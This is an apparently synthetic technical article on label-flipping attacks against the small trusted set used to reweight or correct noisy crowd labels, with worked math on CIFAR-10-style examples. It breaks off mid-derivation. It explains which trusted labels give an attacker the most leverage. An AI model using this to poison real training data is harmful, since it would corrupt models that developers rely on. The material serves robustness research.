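# Poisoning attacks on the trusted subset used to correct weak labels

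## How a small trusted set corrects weak labels, and what an attacker could change

A poisoning attack on a trusted set corrupts a machine-learning model through the few training labels that have been carefully checked. A label is the answer that comes with a training example, such as the word "truck" for a photograph of a truck. A classifier learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the labels. Good labels are expensive, so many projects combine a small trusted set, checked by experts, with a large collection of weak labels, which are cheap labels of uncertain quality from crowd workers, automatic rules or a weaker model. Developers use the trusted set to decide which weak labels to believe, so an attacker who falsifies part of it also changes how developers judge the weak labels.

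Research papers also call the trusted set by other names, such as clean validation set, meta set, base set, root dataset and verified set. Its labels are called trusted labels or gold labels because developers treat them as correct, though they may be wrong.

### An example with numbers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as truck, ship and frog. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images. Three different workers labelled each image. Base pay was $0.03 for ten images, so one label for every image cost $150 before bonuses. With a single worker's label per image, 17 to 18 percent of the labels were wrong, or close to 9,000. A majority vote among the three workers cut the error rate to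 9.03 percent, at three times the price. Workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than they confused most other pairs of classes.

Suppose an expert now checks 500 of those images, 50 from each class. This is a realistic number. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that assume anywhere from 100 verified examples to 10,000, which is a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images.

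Five hundred labels are too few to train a good model alone. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) warn in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that a network trained on such a small set would overfit badly, learning those particular images and failing on new ones. A large network trained on the crowd labels can fit the wrong ones, whatever their proportion. Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020) add in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* that networks tend to learn the easy, correctly labelled images first and memorize the errors later. Trusted-set correction combines the two collections by reweighting, filtering or rewriting the weak labels.

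Reweighting keeps the crowd labels but gives each one a weight that sets how much it counts in training. If the expert labels suggest that an image labelled "automobile" shows a truck, that label's weight falls towards zero. Filtering drops suspect examples. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, does this for tampered images. It compares every training image with a small set that inspectors have verified, some as clean and some as poisoned, and discards the images that look more like the poisoned ones. Rewriting changes the labels themselves or adjusts training to account for their errors. A developer can count how often the crowd wrote "automobile" where the expert wrote "truck", and use the resulting table of error rates to correct for that confusion across all 50,000 images.

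Reweighting can act as filtering for part of training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common form of reweighting for very wide networks and two well-separated classes. It proves that the weights of wrongly labelled examples fall to zero early in training, those of correctly labelled examples rise to one, and the weights of wrongly labelled examples stay at zero until the model fits the trusted set closely.

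Some methods do without a trusted set. Cordeiro and Carneiro describe the popular "small-loss trick", which keeps the examples on which the model's error is low and assumes that the others have wrong labels. However, a hard image with a correct label also produces a high error. Ren and colleagues make a more general objection. A developer should favour low-error examples when labels are noisy, but high-error examples when one class is rare, since those probably belong to the rare class. A developer cannot tell from the training data alone which rule applies, so Ren and colleagues argue that some outside standard has to guide the training. The trusted set provides that standard, which makes it both useful and attractive to an attacker.

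### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms. The simplest kind of poisoning is the label flip, which replaces a correct label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. Other attackers subtly alter an image but keep its correct label, or plant a visual pattern that triggers a chosen error whenever it appears later. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they modify labels, inputs or both. Falsifying trusted labels is a label-only attack.

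Attackers also have different goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which lower accuracy in general, from targeted attacks, which cause chosen errors and leave overall accuracy about the same. Making a model classify one particular truck as an automobile would be a targeted attack. In ordinary training, label flips are better suited to targeted attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that an indiscriminate label-flipping attack may need to poison a large percentage of the examples, whereas several mislabelled examples can teach a model one specific mistake.

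The attack budget, written *k*, is the number of labels the attacker can change. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) defines the attacker's problem as finding the best flips within a given budget. (A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find.) An attacker could put five flips among the 500 expert labels all on trucks, whereas five random mistakes would probably scatter over several classes. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far less effective than the best ones, and that finding the best ones is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Even the small example, with 500 labels, ten classes and exactly five flips, has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ combinations, far too many to try them all.

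### The attacker picks the data, the victim trains on it

To choose changes well, an attacker has to predict how each one will affect training. This can be framed as bilevel optimization, in which the objective of an outer optimization problem depends on the solution of an inner one.

A toy case has the same structure. Suppose "training" means finding the number θ with the smallest total squared distance to five reported values. The solution is always their average. Four honest reports are 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the attacker chooses the fifth, *v*, from between 0 and 10. The solution to the inner problem is therefore θ\*(*v*) = (20 + *v*)/5. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses *v* to move θ\*(*v*) as far as possible from 5, the honest average. The attacker can change θ only through *v*, and the most damaging choices are *v* = 10, which gives θ = 6, and *v* = 0, which gives θ = 4.

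For a real classifier, a full training run takes the place of the average. Cinà and colleagues write the standard problem, here in slightly shortened notation, as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta).$$

The right-hand part describes the victim's training, where "arg min" means the parameters θ that minimize the training error 𝓛. *D* is the clean training data, and *D*ₚ with the superscript δ is the attacker's share of the data after the manipulation δ. On the left, the attacker searches the set Δ of permitted manipulations for the one that maximizes the trained model's error *L* on *V*, a set of clean validation examples. In a targeted attack, the outer line changes so that the attacker keeps the error on *V* low while pushing the model towards the wrong answer on chosen examples.

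Early work solved this problem for simple models. Biggio and colleagues studied label manipulation against support vector machines in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov calculated how the machine's solution shifts as an attacker moves a training point, then moved the point in the direction that increased error. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that these early methods needed an exact solution to the inner problem, which is not available for neural networks.

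Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, got around this by approximating training with a limited number of steps and tracing the effect of a poisoned example back through them. The calculation used so much memory that they crafted one poisoned example at a time, and, according to Goldblum and colleagues, they applied it only to a single-layer network. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, applied the approach to modern networks. They optimized all the poisoned images together and succeeded against models that they trained through Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internals they could not see. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, still use the same two-level formula but give the attacker a second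 objective, to avoid detection.

### Correction adds a third level

The developers also face a bilevel problem. In Ren and colleagues' formulation of reweighting, the inner level trains a model on the weighted weak labels, and the outer level picks the weights that give this model the lowest error on the trusted set. Solving this exactly would require running one optimization loop inside another, which takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm updates the weights at every training step by comparing weak examples with trusted ones.

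Ren and colleagues also proved that their algorithm never increases the error on the trusted set, provided that the error function is smooth enough and the training steps are small enough. The proof does not require the trusted labels to be correct, so the guarantee still holds if five of them are false, but agreement with those false labels then counts as success.

An attack on the trusted set puts an attacker on top of these two levels. Neither Cinà and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues write down the combined problem, but it follows from joining their formulas:

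$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\tilde{y}}\quad & A\big(\theta^*(w^*)\big), \quad \text{with } \tilde{y}_j \neq y_j \text{ for at most } k \text{ of the } M \text{ trusted labels},\\
\text{where}\quad & w^* \in \arg\min_{w \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(w);\, x_j, \tilde{y}_j\big)\\
\text{and}\quad & \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell\big(\theta;\, u_i, z_i\big).
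\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *M* and *N* are the numbers of trusted and weak examples, 500 and 50,000 in the example.
- *x*ⱼ is a trusted image, *y*ⱼ its original label, and *ỹ*ⱼ its label after the attack.
- *k* is the attack budget.
- *u*ᵢ is a weakly labelled image and *z*ᵢ its weak label.
- *w*ᵢ is the weight of that example, and *w*\* is the full set of weights that the correction method picks.
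- θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ\*(*w*) for the parameters that result from training with the weights *w*.
- ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's prediction departs from the label.
- *A* is the attacker's score, for instance the share of trucks that the finished model takes for automobiles.

The lines are in chronological order. The attacker changes at most *k* trusted labels. The correction method then picks weights that make the model agree with the altered trusted set. Finally, the model trains on the weighted crowd labels.

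The false labels *ỹ* appear only in the middle line, so they affect the model only through the weights. Under pure reweighting, a false trusted label can raise the weight of mistakes that crowd workers have already made, or lower the weight of their correct answers, but it cannot add a new wrong label to the training data. This limit may matter little where the crowd has supplied thousands of mistakes, many of them trucks labeled "automobile". It weakens further if developers add the trusted examples to the training data, as Ren and colleagues assume they do, because the false labels then appear in the bottom line too.

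The other kinds of correction change only the middle line. Filtering sets each weight to either zero or one. Rewriting produces new labels *z*ᵢ instead of weights, by optimization or simple counting, so a false trusted label can lead to wrong labels that no crowd worker wrote.

Solving all three levels exactly would be harder than solving either of the two-level problems. A real attacker would use an approximation, and there are approximate methods for choosing which labels to flip. Zhao and colleagues describe a label-only attack on ordinary training data. They treat the choice of flips as a bilevel problem and move step by step towards more damaging labels. The attack also works on models whose internals the attacker does not know.

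### What the attacker knows, can touch and wants

A threat model sets out these assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its training settings, which here would include the weak labels, the trusted set and the correction method. This strong assumption is mainly used to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and observe the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might hold similar data, work out the most damaging label flips on a substitute model and hope that they also damage the real one. Someone who labels part of the trusted set sees at least those images and the labelling instructions, and so starts out knowing more than a black-box attacker.

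The attacker in the three-level formula can change up to *k* trusted labels, but cannot change the images, the weak labels, the training code or the inputs to the finished model. An attacker may have even less access than this. For example, a person who labelled 100 of the 500 expert images can flip labels only among those 100, even if flipping others would do more damage.

Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker cannot alter the trusted set. In Han and colleagues' threat model, the attacker tampers with the large training set but cannot reach the defender's verified examples. Cinà and colleagues likewise list a separate, clean validation set among the resources a defender may have. Han and colleagues nevertheless criticise earlier defences for assuming that the verified set is pure, and see that assumption, rather than the set's size, as the difficulty.

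The chance of discovering an attack depends partly on whether it is indiscriminate or targeted. Vassilev and colleagues observe that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, but these measures are reliable only if the test labels are correct. If developers test the model on the same 500 expert labels used for the correction, they will score it against falsified labels that the correction has already tuned it to match. A separate, untouched test set would reveal a general loss of accuracy but could easily miss a targeted attack on a handful of images.

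### Five weak flips and five trusted flips

Suppose the attacker can flip five labels and chooses crowd labels. This adds five errors to the roughly 9,000 already in the training data. Developers adopted the correction method to discount such errors using the expert labels. Any flip that the method misses affects only one of 50,000 training examples.

The pipeline can't check five flipped expert labels this way, because it has no better labels to compare them with. Each flipped label also helps determine the weights of many crowd labels. This influence is called leverage, meaning how much the corrected dataset or the trained model changes when one label changes. A trusted label should have more leverage than a weak one, but how much more depends on the correction method and on the labels the attacker leaves unchanged. For example, if all five flips fall on trucks, 45 correct truck labels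 still counteract them.

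## Reweighting by gradient agreement with the trusted set

If five of the 50 expert labels on trucks are false, the other 45 counteract them only for crowd-labeled images that the correction method treats as similar to those 45. In the reweighting algorithm of Ren and colleagues, this similarity is a dot product of gradients, and one can use it to calculate how many crowd labels a single false expert label promotes or suppresses.

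### One step of the algorithm

A gradient lists, for each parameter of a model, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary training draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Before each move, Ren and colleagues also calculate how much each example in the batch should count. Suppose the algorithm has drawn a batch of *n* weakly labeled examples and *m* trusted ones. Trusted sets are usually so small that *m* can equal *M*, the size of the whole set. One step then runs as follows.

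1. **Trial update.** The algorithm gives each weak example a provisional weight εᵢ and works out where one training move with those weights would lead: $\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, g_i$. Here θₜ stands for the current parameters, α for the step size and *g*ᵢ for the gradient of weak example *i*.
2. **Trusted loss.** It computes the average loss on the trusted examples at the trial parameters.
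3. **Derivative.** It differentiates the trusted loss with respect to each εᵢ, at the point where all the provisional weights are zero. The derivative is the rate at which the trusted loss would change if example *i* began to count. With its sign reversed, it becomes the example's score *s*ᵢ, so a positive score means that training on the example would help.
4. **Clipping.** It replaces every negative score with zero. A negative weight would push the model to increase its error on an example, and this usually makes training unstable.
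5. **Normalization.** It divides each remaining score by their total, so that the weights in the batch sum to one. If no score is positive, all the weights are zero.

The algorithm then uses these weights for the actual parameter update and starts again with a new batch. Only the parameters carry over, so an example can have a large weight in one step and zero weight in a later one. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

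### Why the weight is a sum of dot products

Let *h*ⱼ be the gradient of trusted example *j* at the current parameters. Raising εᵢ moves the trial parameters by −α*g*ᵢ for each unit of weight, and a small move changes the loss on trusted example *j* by the dot product of that move with *h*ⱼ. Averaging over the trusted examples and reversing the sign gives

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j \cdot g_i .$$

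A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so an update that helps one example also helps the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, the trusted gradients average (2, −1), and four weak examples have the gradients (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The dot products are 2, 3, −1 and −3. Clipping sets the last two to zero, and normalization gives the first two examples weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

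For an ordinary layered network, Ren and colleagues split each dot product further into a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer multiplied by the similarity of their error signals, which depend on the labels. A trusted example therefore has a strong effect on a weak one only if the network represents the two images similarly. Flipping a trusted label changes only the similarity of the error signals, so the flipped label affects the same weak examples as the correct label did, but in a different direction.

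### The leverage of one trusted label

Each of the *M* trusted labels has a weight of 1/*M* in the outer objective, or 0.2 percent when *M* = 500. If an attacker flips the label of trusted example *j*, changing its gradient from *h*ⱼ to *h̃*ⱼ, the score of weak example *i* changes by (α/*M*)(*h̃*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ)·*g*ᵢ.

The factor 1/*M* scales every term in the sum equally, so it doesn't reduce the influence of an altered term relative to the others. Clipping depends only on whether the total is positive, and normalization rescales the weights that remain. The effect of the change depends on how the altered term compares with the other terms for the same weak example, most of which may be close to zero. A trusted label therefore has the most influence where few other trusted examples are similar.

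*Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum to look for faulty trusted examples. Its tool, Reweighter, calculates the influence of each trusted example on each weak one separately. In the paper's example, one bad trusted example causes two good weak examples to get negative weights and a bad weak example to get a positive weight. Reducing the trusted example's own weight to zero improves the result. The tool is meant for accidental faults, such as those that arise when software picks the trusted examples.

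#### A region with one trusted label

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let the two classes be truck (+1) and automobile (−1), and let the model be logistic regression, which computes the number θ·*x* from an image's features *x* and answers "truck" if it is positive. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−*y* θ·*x*)). At θ = 0 the gradient of this loss is −*yx*/2, so the score of weak image *u*ᵢ with label *z*ᵢ is

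$$s_i = \frac{\alpha}{4M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_i\,\tilde y_j\,(x_j\cdot u_i).$$

Now suppose 1,000 of the crowd-labelled images show fire engines. The crowd correctly labelled 600 of them "truck" and mislabelled the other 400 "automobile". All fire engines have the same feature vector, which has length 1 and is orthogonal to every other image's feature vector (their dot product is zero). The trusted set contains one fire engine.

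Only that trusted example contributes to the scores of the 1,000 weak examples, and each score is α*z*ᵢ*ỹ*/4*M*. If the trusted label is correct, the 600 correctly labeled weak examples get positive weight and the 400 wrong ones get zero. If the attacker flips it, only the 400 wrong ones get positive weight.

The signs of the scores never change during training, because at any parameter values the gradient of the logistic loss is −*yx* multiplied by a positive number. One false trusted label therefore makes the model learn about fire engines only from the 400 wrong labels, and it classifies every fire engine as an automobile. Without any correction, it would have classified them correctly, because equal weights lead it to assign "truck" a probability of 0.6, the share of correct crowd labels.

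If all 1,000 crowd labels were correct, the flip would set all their weights to zero, and the model would learn nothing about fire engines.

#### Two and three trusted labels

If the trusted set holds two fire engines and the attacker flips one label, their gradients cancel at θ = 0. All 1,000 weak examples then get zero weight, and the model continues to favor neither label. If the set holds three fire engines and the attacker flips one, two labels are still correct. The correct weak examples keep a positive score, a third of its size before the attack, and the wrong ones stay at zero.

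| Trusted fire engines | False labels | 600 correct weak labels | 400 wrong weak labels | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | positive weight | zero | truck |
| 1 | 1 | zero | positive weight | automobile |
| 2 | 1 | zero | zero | nothing |
| 3 | 1 | positive weight | zero | truck, with limited confidence |
| 3 | 2 | zero | positive weight | automobile, with limited confidence |

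The table shows the weights at the start of training. In the cases with three trusted labels, the weights change later because an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the other class. As the predicted probability that fire engines are trucks rises, the gradients from the two correct labels shrink and the gradient from the false one grows. The two correct labels' gradients together balance the false one's when the probability of "truck" reaches two thirds. Above that, the scores change sign, the 400 wrong labels gain weight, and training lowers the probability again.

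In general, an attacker must flip half of the trusted labels in such a region to cancel their effect, and more than half to reverse it. With five flips, an attacker could reverse five regions that each contain one trusted label, or one region that contains nine. If all 50 expert-labelled trucks were identical, five flips would leave 45 labels against five, and the scores would fall by only a fifth.

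Having ten classes makes the attack somewhat easier at the start of training. If we consider only the last layer of a network that initially gives each class a probability of 0.1, the error signals of two examples have a dot product of 0.9 if their labels agree and −0.1 if they differ. A weak "automobile" label on a truck then gets positive weight as soon as more than a tenth of the similar trusted examples are also labeled "automobile". For 50 identical trusted trucks, five flipped labels are exactly at that threshold (5 × 0.9 − 45 × 0.1 = 0). A sixth would bring trucks that the crowd mislabeled as automobiles back into training, although the correctly labeled majority would still outweigh them in the end.

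#### From the example to real networks

These results are derived in an idealized model. A limited search found no published attack that optimizes which trusted labels to flip against a reweighting method, so the size of the effect in a deep network is an open question. Real fire engines share features with other trucks, and correct labels on those trucks would offset part of the damage.

An attacker would also have to find trusted examples with few similar neighbours. Computing exact gradients requires access to the model, but rough substitutes may be enough, since the correction also works with approximations. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, add up the dot products from only about four layers of a network, which cuts the time per training step from 933 to 284 milliseconds and slightly improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues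 replace the gradients with the features in the network's last hidden layer. With 20 percent of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, this reaches 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 91.4 percent using gradients. A gray-box attacker could plausibly estimate similar features from a substitute network.

### Meta-Weight-Net

Weights recalculated at every step can fluctuate a good deal. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a second, very small network to produce them. This weighting network has one hidden layer of 100 units, takes an example's current loss as its only input, and returns a weight between zero and one. It is trained together with the main network. At each step, the algorithm calculates the same average dot product for every weak example in the batch. If the result is positive, the algorithm adjusts the weighting network to give more weight to examples with that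 loss, and if it is negative, less.

With 1,000 trusted images and 40 percent of the weak labels replaced at random, Shu and colleagues report 89.27 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.92 percent for the method of Ren and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures are 67.73 and 60.79 percent. The learned function usually gives less weight to examples with a high loss. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shop photographs with labels derived from the sellers' text, they used a trusted set of 7,000 images, and the weight first rises with the loss and then falls.

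Because Meta-Weight-Net uses one shared function to weight all examples, an attacker has much less control over one small region than under the method of Ren and colleagues. In the fire-engine example, every image has the same loss at θ = 0, so the 600 correct and 400 wrong examples get equal weights whatever the trusted label is. Later the losses separate, and a false label pushes the function to favour the wrong examples, which have high loss. However, the same function also weights the other 49,000 images, and their trusted labels push it the other way. To change the function substantially, the attacker would need enough false labels to shift the average over the whole trusted set, and the damage would then spread to every class. These conclusions too are derived from the method's structure.

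### Three phases of reweighting

The fire-engine model is linear. For neural networks, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues describes three phases through which reweighting comes to give correctly labeled examples a weight of one and mislabeled examples a weight of zero.

- The early phase, in which the weights separate, takes 1 + 1/(*m*βγ) steps, where β is the product of the step sizes for the model and for the weights, and γ measures how well the classes separate.
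- In the filtering phase, the separation holds while the model fits the trusted set.
- In the post-filtering phase, the model's errors on the trusted set have become so small that approximation errors can outweigh the signal from it. The theorem no longer guarantees that wrong examples have zero weight.

The theorem applies to sufficiently wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, a squared loss and two classes labelled +1 and −1. The output must be zero at the start of training, and the step sizes must be suitable. The neural tangent kernel *K*, which is the dot product of the gradients of the model's output for two images, must be greater than γ for every pair of images from the same class and less than −γ for every pair from different classes. *K* does not depend on the images' labels because it uses gradients of the output rather than the loss. Zhang and colleagues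 show how to relax the condition on *K* somewhat, for example by subtracting a constant from all its values. They also assume that every trusted label is correct.

In an experiment with two classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the weights went through the three phases, and the weights of mislabeled examples drifted slightly above zero at the end. Late failures can be much larger. When Zhang and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with half of the weak labels wrong, accuracy peaked at 85.6 percent and then fell to 74.5 percent by the last pass through the data, even though the trusted labels were clean.

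#### The early phase with false trusted labels

At the start of training, the weight of weak example *i* moves in the direction

$$d_i = z_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} K(u_i, x_j)\,\tilde y_j .$$

The theorem covers only clean trusted labels, but nothing prevents one from putting false labels into this formula. What follows is such a derivation, not a result that Zhang and colleagues prove. Let *c*ᵢ be +1 if the weak label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Under the condition on *K*, every honest trusted label contributes a term with the sign of *c*ᵢ, and every false one a term with the opposite sign:

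$$d_i = c_i\Big(\sum_{\text{honest } j}|K(u_i,x_j)| \;-\; \sum_{\text{false } j}|K(u_i,x_j)|\Big).$$

A weakly labeled example's weight moves in the right direction as long as the honest labels have more total similarity to the example than the false labels do. If all similarities are equally strong, five false labels among 500 leave 98 percent of the signal, and the early phase lasts about 2 percent longer. The five false labels would reverse the direction only if they were, on average, more than 99 times as similar to the example as the other 495.

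That can happen even when *K* meets the theorem's condition, which sets a minimum similarity but does not require all similarities to be equal. Suppose a weakly labelled fire engine has a similarity of 1 to the only trusted fire engine, whose label is false, and a similarity of magnitude 0.002, with the right sign, to each of the other 499 trusted images. The 499 honest labels contribute 0.998 in total, so the false label outweighs them with its contribution of 1.

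False labels also affect the later phases. As the model learns from correct weak labels, its errors on the honest trusted labels shrink towards zero, while its errors on the false ones approach 2, the distance between +1 and −1. With equal similarities and five false labels in 500, the influences of the honest and false labels cancel out when the error on the honest labels has fallen to 0.02. Below that, wrong weak labels start to regain weight. The model's output for a truck then settles near 0.98 instead of 1, which changes no classification. Five flips spread across a well-covered class are therefore close to harmless, but flips in the sparsely covered parts are dangerous.

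### Random errors and chosen errors

The trusted labels may not need to be correct. In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, Ghosh and Lan trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 randomly corrupted trusted labels and often matched the accuracy it reached with clean ones.

Their argument depends on the loss function that the method applies to the trusted set. Suppose each trusted label, with probability ρ, gives way to a class drawn at random from all *C* classes. The expected gradient of a trusted example is then

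$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla \ell(y) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{C}\,\nabla\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ell(c),$$

where ℓ(*c*) is the loss that the example would have with label *c*. For some losses, called symmetric, the sum over all classes is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Mean absolute error is one of them. It equals 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label, and over ten classes it always adds up to 18. Only the first term is left, which is the clean gradient multiplied by 1 − ρ. The expected direction has not changed, whatever errors the weak labels contain.

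The measurements fit the theorem. On CIFAR-100 with 60 percent random label noise, false trusted labels lowered Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy by more than seven points under its usual loss, cross-entropy. Under mean absolute error, its accuracy was 63.79 percent with false trusted labels, slightly above the 63.29 percent with clean ones.

This result does not extend to errors that an attacker chooses. The theorem describes an average over many possible corruptions, but a project has one trusted set, whose errors stay fixed during training. In the region with a single trusted fire engine, two classes and ρ = 0.4, the trusted label is correct with probability 0.8 and false with probability 0.2, so the average gradient is 0.6 times the clean one, as the theorem states. In one trusted set out of five, however, the weights of all 1,000 fire engines are reversed, and longer training does not help.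 Errors average out only across many similar trusted examples, so Ghosh and Lan expect the noisy gradient to approximate the clean one when batches are relatively large.

An attacker also chooses which labels to corrupt. With five random errors among 500 trusted labels, any particular label has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. An attacker who knows that a label is the only one in its region can flip it every time.

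With a symmetric loss and two classes, a correct label and a false one on the same image have exactly opposite gradients. When several trusted examples share an image, the majority label therefore always determines the direction of their combined gradient. This improves on the logistic loss when one of three labels is false, because under the logistic loss the model's confidence in the correct label stops rising at two thirds. The symmetric loss makes no difference when an image's only label is false.

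Ghosh and Lan limit the theorem to uniform noise and note that it does not hold if all the wrong labels in a class name the same other class, as when an attacker relabels trucks as automobiles. In their experiments, Meta-Weight-Net coped with this noise too. With 30 percent of the labels in each class flipped to another class, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.01 percent with noisy trusted labels and 91.01 percent with clean ones. But 70 percent of the trusted labels in every class were correct, and Meta-Weight-Net's shared function leaves little room for local damage. Neither condition necessarily holds when an attacker flips a few well-chosen trusted labels against the method of Ren and colleagues.

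The same experiments indicate that accuracy can stay stable even when the weighting network generally gives wrong labels more weight than correct ones. Ghosh and Lan measured how well the weights separated correct weak labels from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-10 with 15 percent of the labels flipped in this way, separation under cross-entropy was 0.986 with clean trusted labels and 0.269 with false ones, while accuracy was 93.73 and 93.75 percent. With mean absolute error, the separation stayed at 0.981.

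### The size and choice of the trusted set

Reweighting needs few trusted examples. Ren and colleagues varied the number of trusted images on CIFAR-10 after changing 40 percent of the weak labels to a single class. With fifteen trusted images across all ten classes, accuracy dropped by only about 2 percent, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning, a common alternative that trains the finished model a little longer on the trusted images, needed about 1,000 to match reweighting.

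A developer who looks only at accuracy would stop at 100 trusted labels or fewer. With 15 labels, each accounts for almost 7 percent of the outer objective, and some classes have only one trusted example. More labels may not improve accuracy when none are poisoned, but they can outweigh a false label if they fall in the same region.

The trusted set helps more when the errors in the weak labels are systematic than when they are random. When Ren and colleagues replaced 40 percent of CIFAR-10's labels at random, their method reached 86.92 percent accuracy with 1,000 trusted images, while random weights that ignored the trusted set reached 86.06 percent. When the wrong labels all went to one class, the method reached 86.73 percent with 100 trusted images, while random weights reached only 69.51 percent. Systematic errors are also the most useful to an attacker, who only has to raise the weights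 of examples that share a mistake for the model to learn it.

Accuracy also depends on which examples are in the trusted set. In *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing which images experts label. With 60 percent of CIFAR-10's weak labels replaced at random, a model without correction reached 77.74 percent accuracy. Reweighting with 50 randomly chosen trusted images lowered this to 73.56 percent, while the better of their two selection methods raised it to 80.36 percent. They also tested what they call adversarial noise, in which all the changed labels of a class become the same wrong class. Accuracy was then 40.24 percent without correction, 76.02 percent with random selection and 80.88 percent with their method. In both tests, the errors were only in the weak labels, and the trusted labels were correct.

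Another measurement by Wu and colleagues suggests that sparsely covered regions exist in practice. On MNIST with 80 percent of the labels wrong, they measured how well the weights separated correct from wrong labels, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale. With randomly chosen trusted images, the score was 0.922 for the whole training set but only 0.589 for the 1,000 images closest to the boundary between classes. Their selection methods raised the score for those 1,000 images to 0.775 and 0.854.

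Both methods look for trusted examples whose gradients have large dot products with those of the weak examples. They cluster the weak examples by gradient and choose the image nearest the centre of each cluster. This saves experts from labelling near-duplicates, but near-duplicates protected the region with three trusted fire engines. If each cluster has only one trusted label, little counteracts a flip. Wu and colleagues do not test this, but the formula implies that the selection that makes the best use of correct labels also gives each false label more influence. An attacker hired to label the chosen images would not have to search for influential ones.

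Software can also choose the trusted set without any expert. Xu and colleagues use a statistical model to divide the training data into probably clean and probably wrong labels, then treat the probably clean group as trusted. They find that this works notably better than a small, verified set because the group is much larger, though its size and quality considerably affect training. Each label makes up a smaller share of a larger set, but an attacker no longer needs access to expert labels, because any falsified crowd label that the model classifies as clean becomes trusted.

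## Rewriting labels with an estimated error matrix or with the fewest changes

Reweighting can promote or suppress crowd workers' labels, but it cannot replace them. Gold Loss Correction and DUTI are less restricted. Gold Loss Correction uses the trusted set to estimate how often the weak labeller confuses each pair of classes, and adjusts the training loss to match. DUTI searches for the fewest label changes that make a trained model agree with the trusted set. A false trusted label distorts the error rates that Gold Loss Correction estimates, and it can lead DUTI to propose changing correct labels.

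### How Gold Loss Correction works

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. They wanted training to withstand severe errors in the weak labels, including those an attacker plants, and assumed that the trusted labels are clean.

Gold Loss Correction relies on an error matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each weak label. The entry in row *a* and column *b* is the probability that an example of class *a* receives the weak label *b*. The method doesn't need any image to have both a crowd label and an expert label, as a simple count of disagreements would. It has three steps.

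1. **Learn the weak labels.** A network trains on the weak labels alone. For each image, this weak-label network then outputs a probability for each weak label, such as 0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "automobile".
2. **Average over the trusted set.** The method runs the weak-label network on the trusted images and averages its outputs over all images with the same trusted label. The average over the trusted trucks becomes the "truck" row of the matrix.
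3. **Train the final network.** For a weakly labelled image, the method multiplies the final network's class probabilities by the matrix and compares the result with the weak label. For a trusted image, it skips the matrix and compares the probabilities directly with the trusted label.

In symbols, the second step is

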